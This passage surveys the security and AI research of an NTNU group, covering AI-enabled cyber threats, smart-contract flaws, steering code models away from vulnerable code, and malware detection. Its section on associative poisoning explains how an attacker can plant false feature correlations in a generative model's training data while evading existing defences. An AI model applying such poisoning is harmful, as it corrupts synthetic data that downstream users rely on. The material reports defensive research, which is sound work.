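In the driving-licence paper, Li and colleagues warned of "smart attacks", in which attackers use AI against the AI components of autonomous systems. They thought that few people had carried out such attacks yet but expected them to come. Kaloudi and Li followed this up in 2020 with *The AI-based cyber threat landscape*, a survey in *ACM Computing Surveys*. They grouped known and proposed malicious uses of AI by the stage of an attack at which each would help, and applied this framework to an imaginary attack on a smart electricity grid. The framework helps defenders see where existing protections depend on the attacker being a slow human. The survey predates today's large language models, so its examples are more dated than its framework. A year later, Torstein Meyer, Kaloudi and Li reviewed the malicious use of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial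 and error.

Kaloudi's doctoral thesis, *Understanding and Analyzing Emergent Misbehavior on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023), focused on one threat, the use of machine learning to feed a system false sensor data. It included a taxonomy of these deceptions. Kaloudi and Li published a review of the subject in 2025, by which time Kaloudi was a researcher at NTNU's Department of Information Security and Communication Technology.

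False sensor data can make even a perfectly verified controller fail, because the proof does not cover its sensors. A simple check will catch a reading that changes impossibly fast, but machine learning can help an attacker produce readings that look normal. Comparing sensors that work on different physical principles is a more promising defence, because the attacker then has to falsify several sensors' readings so that they agree.

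Safety engineers mostly study accidents and security engineers mostly study attacks, so both can miss failures that involve a combination of the two. *AST-SafeSec*, which Kaloudi and Li published in 2023, addressed this with adaptive stress testing, in which a search program controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as sensor noise or the movements of other vehicles. The program uses the result of each run to steer the next one towards a failure, and it favours likely sequences of events over unlikely ones. If a collision requires two independent events that each occur in one run out of a thousand, random simulation will find it about once in a million runs, but a guided search may find it much sooner.

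Likelihood is harder to define when a search combines accidental faults with attacks. Engineers can use past failures to estimate how often a sensor breaks, but attackers choose when to act. An attacker who learns that a false reading is dangerous only when a certain sensor is down can wait for that moment, which makes an otherwise very rare combination quite likely. Any ranking of the failures that such a search finds therefore depends on what the engineers assume about the attacker.

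## Language models, smart contracts and poisoned training data, 2020 to 2026

Blockchain research makes up a large share of Li's recent publications. A blockchain is a shared record. Many computers keep copies of it and follow common rules about which new entries to accept, so no single owner can quietly rewrite it. Anyone can read every transaction on a public blockchain, so attackers' behavior is easier to study there than on an electricity grid.

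From 2020 to 2023, Li led PaaSforChain, a project funded by the Research Council of Norway to develop blockchain platforms for managing supply chains. With a blockchain, a fishing company, a processing plant and a shop could share a record that none of them controls. Entries could still be false, because a blockchain cannot check them against the actual fish. In 2025, Li and two postdoctoral researchers, Mohd Sameen Chishti and Damilare Peter Oyinloye, published a paper on a seafood application that uses the EU's blockchain infrastructure.

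Jakob Notland's doctoral thesis, completed in 2025, examined how blockchains change and who governs the changes. If only some of a blockchain's computers adopt a new rule, one group may accept transactions that the other rejects. Notland, Li and Mariusz Nowostawski published two studies of how Bitcoin's rules have changed. With Peter Haro, they also reviewed design flaws in bridges, which connect blockchains to each other.

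### Reported flaws that attackers left alone

A smart contract is a program stored and run on a blockchain. Many contracts hold money, and developers can rarely change one after deploying it, so finding flaws beforehand is important. Automatic detectors report many flaws, but earlier studies had found that attackers exploited few of them. Tianyuan Hu, a visiting doctoral student from Southeast University in China, investigated the reasons with Li, Bixin Li and André Storhaug in *Why Smart Contracts Reported as Vulnerable Were Not Exploited* (2024).

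Hu and colleagues ran seven detectors on 136,969 contracts, and the detectors reported 4,364 as vulnerable. The researchers judged 75.27% of these unexploitable, which leaves about 1,080 that an attacker could have exploited. They found from transaction logs that attackers had exploited only 66, about 6% of the exploitable contracts and 1.5% of those reported. (The abstract gives the second figure as 0.015%, apparently by adding a percent sign to the fraction 0.015.) They also identified 11 reasons for the detectors' mistakes and six factors that may make attackers less likely to exploit a real flaw.

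For example, a contract may have a function that sends its whole balance to any address, but only when the owner calls it. A detector that looks at the transfer and ignores the check on the caller will raise a false alarm. *Do Automated Fixes Truly Mitigate Smart Contract Exploits?* (2025) later reported the same sort of problem in a standard set of test contracts. Researchers tried to exploit 143 contracts labelled vulnerable and failed with 52. In 30 of those 52, the flaw was only theoretical, because only the owner could reach it or it did no harm.

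The low number of attacks gives owners only limited reassurance. Hu and colleagues started from the detectors' reports, so their figures leave out flaws that all seven missed. An exploitable contract that holds no money today may also hold a lot next year. The result is more useful for deciding which warnings to investigate first. Detectors still give little help with this because, according to *V2E* (2026), the vast majority of proposed methods cannot confirm that an attacker could trigger a flaw or cannot assess the damage it would do.

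### Steering a code model away from known flaws

Language models that write code learn from existing programs, including vulnerable ones. Removing the vulnerable examples and retraining the model is thorough but slow, and people often discover the flaws only after developers have started using the model. Storhaug, Li and Hu (2023) proposed a faster fix in *Efficient Avoidance of Vulnerabilities in Auto-completed Smart Contract Code Using Vulnerability-constrained Decoding*.

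A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or symbol) at a time, after giving every possible next token a probability. The method uses this in three steps:

1. Train a model to complete smart contracts. Storhaug and colleagues started with GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters (adjustable numbers) that the research group EleutherAI had released in 2021. They collected about 2.2 million contracts, removed near-duplicates and trained the model on the remaining 186,397. This took just over a week on ten graphics processors (GPUs).
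2. Teach the model to label flaws. The researchers took contracts with known vulnerabilities from the data behind Hu's study and put a label naming the type of flaw in front of each vulnerable line. They trained the model on 941 labelled flaws, which took about an hour on four GPUs. It learned to write a label when it was about to write a vulnerable line.
3. Forbid the labels. While the model is writing, the software sets the probability of every label to zero, so the model has to continue in some other way.

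In an invented example, the model begins a new line and gives a 60% probability to a label, 30% to a command that checks a condition and 10% to everything else. If the label is forbidden, the other probabilities rise to 75% and 25%, and the model writes the command. In one real case, the original code allowed refunds after a certain time, which is risky if an attacker can influence the blockchain's clock. The steered model checked a stored refund status instead.

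Forbidding the label does not stop the model from writing a vulnerable line without it, so the method depends on how well the model has learned to connect the label with vulnerable code. Storhaug and colleagues tested this on 176 flaws they had kept out of the labelled training data. They gave the model the code above each vulnerable line and examined the code it wrote next.

Before the labelling step, 123 of the 173 completions that the researchers could classify were vulnerable (71%). After it, with the labels still allowed, 129 of 176 were vulnerable. The researchers then counted repeated flaws of the same type in a contract only once. This left 93 flaws, of which the model had labelled 58 correctly (62%). Forbidding the labels avoided 39 of those 58, which is the 67% reported in the paper's abstract. If the flaws that the model failed to label are included, the method avoided 42% of the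 93.

Storhaug and colleagues estimated that the share of secure code rose from 30% to 60%. They excluded repeated flaws because the model seemed to have memorised some of them. With the repeats included, the same calculation gives a secure share of about 50%.

In around half of the examples, the model avoided the flaw by producing only blank space. The researchers thought that no code was better than vulnerable code, which is reasonable if a developer can write the missing part. They checked only for the original type of flaw, so a completion that replaced it with a different one could count as secure. On ordinary contracts, the labelling step hardly changed how closely the model's code matched the developers' code. The method is best seen as a quick fix until somebody can retrain the model properly.

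### ChatGPT as a student, and cheaper training for test writers

Li teaches a software security course that more than 200 NTNU students take each year. For the exercises, the staff build a web application and plant flaws in it for students to find and fix. In *Evaluating the Impact of ChatGPT on Exercises of a Software Security Course*, Li, Meland and colleagues (2023) tested whether the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT could find and fix these flaws.

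GPT-4 found 16 of the 28 planted flaws at the first attempt and four more after further questions. Students needed to find only 15. GPT-4 also found four real flaws that the staff had not planted and raised three false alarms. When the researchers asked how to fix ten of the flaws, nine of its answers were satisfactory. The first-attempt count is fairer to compare with a student's, because the teaching assistant who asked the follow-up questions had planted the flaws, and a question about, say, how long login tokens stay valid hints at the answer.

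GPT-4's failures mostly involved context. It didn't notice that a password-reset function never checked its security token. It also gave a faulty answer about encrypting the site's traffic, which required combining settings from seven files. Li and colleagues considered banning ChatGPT but doubted they could enforce a ban when students worked at home. They suggested teaching students to use it and requiring them to find more flaws.

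Unit tests are short programs that check one small part of a larger program. A general code model writes better unit tests after further training on examples, but adjusting all its parameters takes a lot of computation. In *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation*, Storhaug and Li (2024) compared full training with three methods that need less computation. They used ten open models from the CodeGen, Code Llama and StarCoder families, ranging from 350 million to 16 billion parameters.

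LoRA (low-rank adaptation) was the most reliable of the methods that need less computing power than full training. It leaves the model's original tables of numbers unchanged and learns corrections to some of them, storing each correction as the product of two much thinner tables. For example, a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million numbers. If the thin tables are 16 numbers wide, as in this study, they have 131,072 numbers in total, or 0.8% as many. For the largest model, LoRA needed one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, while full training needed six with 40 gigabytes each.

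LoRA often matched or beat full training. Prompt tuning, which learns only a short addition to the model's input, gave the most improvement for each parameter trained, but made the results worse for three of the ten models. The main score measured how closely the generated tests resembled tests written by people, not whether they caught bugs. On a separate set of programming problems, where Storhaug and Li ran the tests, only about 23% passed on average. The study was an early one in a small area. *Large Language Models for Unit Testing* (2025), a literature review, counts 30 studies that used full training and only four that used methods that train fewer parameters.

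The models in all three studies are now old, so their scores from 2023 and 2024 do not show what current models can do. Li and colleagues expected the results of such tests to become outdated quickly. The GPT-4 version they used could take in about 8,000 tokens at a time, compared with between 100,000 and a million for the newest models by 2025. At the end of 2026, the strongest models work through whole code bases, run the programs they write and often finish tasks that would take a skilled developer a day or more.

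### Matching malware to the flaws it exploits

As language models came to accept longer inputs, it became practical to give them much of a program at once. Cristea, Molnes and Li (2025) used this in *MalCVE* to detect malicious software and link it to the vulnerabilities it exploits, as listed in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue of known flaws. Defenders can then see which flaws to repair. In 2017, for example, the WannaCry ransomware spread through a Windows flaw that many organisations had not patched, although Microsoft had released a fix nearly two months earlier.

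MalCVE examines JAR files, the packages used to distribute Java programs. It first turns the file back into readable source code and undoes some of the tricks that hide the code's purpose. For instance, malware may store a command with extra letters scattered through it and remove them only when it runs. A language model then summarises what the code does and classifies it as malicious or harmless. To find the flaws, the tool searches the CVE descriptions for text with a similar meaning, ranks the results by the words they share with the code, and uses a language model to select from them.

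MalCVE detected malware with a mean accuracy of 97% on a set of 3,839 files. Cristea and colleagues reported that it cost about 1/66 as much per file as CrowdStrike Falcon and 1/80 as much as ANY.RUN, two commercial products. When MalCVE linked malware to vulnerabilities, its first ten suggestions contained about 65% of the correct entries. That is good enough to give an analyst a short list, but not to decide automatically what to repair.

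An accuracy of 97% is also less impressive where malware is rare. Suppose one file in 1,000 is malicious, and the tool correctly classifies 97% of both malicious and harmless files. It will probably catch the malicious file, but it will also raise about 30 false alarms. A company could still use the tool to choose files for closer inspection, and the written summary would help the inspector.

### Poisoning the links between features

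Language models and image generators also give attackers a new reason to tamper with training data. Organisations increasingly use generative models to produce synthetic data, for example to avoid sharing real patients' records. If a model has learned something false, the error can pass into every system that uses its output. Earlier attacks on such models usually either made the output worse overall or required control of the training process. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (Mohus, Li and Yang, 2025) describes an attack that needs access only to the training data and leaves the output looking normal.

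Associative poisoning changes how often two features occur together without changing how common either one is. In an invented example, 500 of 1,000 records have feature A and 500 have feature B:

| Records with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | 250 | 350 |
| Only A | 250 | 150 |
| Only B | 250 | 150 |
| Neither | 250 | 350 |

P(A) and P(B) are still 0.5, but P(A and B) has risen from 0.25 to 0.35. Before the change, A and B were independent, so 50% of the records with A also had B. Now 70% do. If A is a diagnosis and B is being male, a model trained on these data may learn that the disease mainly affects men.

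Mohus and colleagues measured the link with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for unrelated features and 1 for features that always occur together:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{P(\text{both})\,P(\text{neither}) - P(\text{only A})\,P(\text{only B})}{\sqrt{P(A)\,P(\text{not }A)\,P(B)\,P(\text{not }B)}}$$

In the example, it starts at (0.25² − 0.25²)/0.25 = 0 and ends at (0.35² − 0.15²)/0.25 = 0.4.

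The proof generalises this by raising the shares with both features and with neither by ε each, and lowering the other two shares by ε each. P(A) and P(B) each gain and lose ε, so the bottom of the fraction stays the same. The top grows by ε because the four shares add up to 1, so the correlation changes in proportion to ε. An attacker can therefore create a link between unrelated features, and for any linked pair, some value of ε removes the link.

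This proves how the training data changes, but not that a model will learn the change. Mohus and colleagues therefore trained two kinds of image generator on photographs of faces, and one of them also on photographs of food. They trained ten clean and ten poisoned models for each setting and used separate classifiers to identify the features in the generated images. The correlation between the two features rose in all six combinations of generator and feature pair. The largest increase was from −0.135 to 0.440, for high cheekbones and being male, and the smallest was from −0.143 to −0.117, for olive oil and eggs. The features stayed about as common as before, and the images looked no worse.

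The attack may be hard to carry out because it requires changing a large share of the training data. In the paper's example with faces, the strongest possible change meant replacing 58% of the training images. In tests on one pair of features, the effect was statistically significant when the attacker controlled more than about 10% of the data. That is still a lot of a large dataset, though an attacker who publishes a dataset controls all of it. Results were more mixed for features that vary continuously, such as the average amount of red in an image.

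Mohus and colleagues found that existing defences are poorly suited to the attack. Many look for unusual individual records, but each poisoned record can be ordinary. Others look for a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave, and this attack has none. Counting how often each feature occurs does not help either. They suggested measuring the link between every pair of labelled features, flagging the strongest links and removing them from the data before training.

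They thought a complete check of this kind would take too many resources to be realistic. That seems too pessimistic for labelled features, since even 1,000 of them form only 499,500 pairs, which a computer can check. Knowing which links should be there is harder. Smoking and lung cancer, for example, are linked in reality, and a defence that removed every strong link would damage the data. Mohus and colleagues acknowledged this problem and proposed using a small trusted dataset or an expert's review to help separate real links from planted ones. The defence also cannot check unlabelled features.

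### Projects and professional roles in 2026

Mohus completed a doctoral thesis on this attack and others in 2026. Storhaug was still a doctoral student with Li in June 2026, when the group also included Oyinloye and Chishti. Since 2025, Li has led AntiGAIAbuse, a project with the University of California, Berkeley. It has a Peder Sather grant and runs until 2027. Its name suggests that it concerns the abuse of generative AI.

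Li was general chair of the 2025 ACM International Conference on the Foundations of Software Engineering (FSE), one of the field's main conferences. Li also chairs the steering committee of EASE, a conference on evaluation and assessment in software engineering, a subject close to that of Li's doctorate. The only interviews on Li's outreach list at NTNU are from 2019 and concern a data tool for finding street lights that could charge electric cars. The list includes no public statements on AI risk or regulation.
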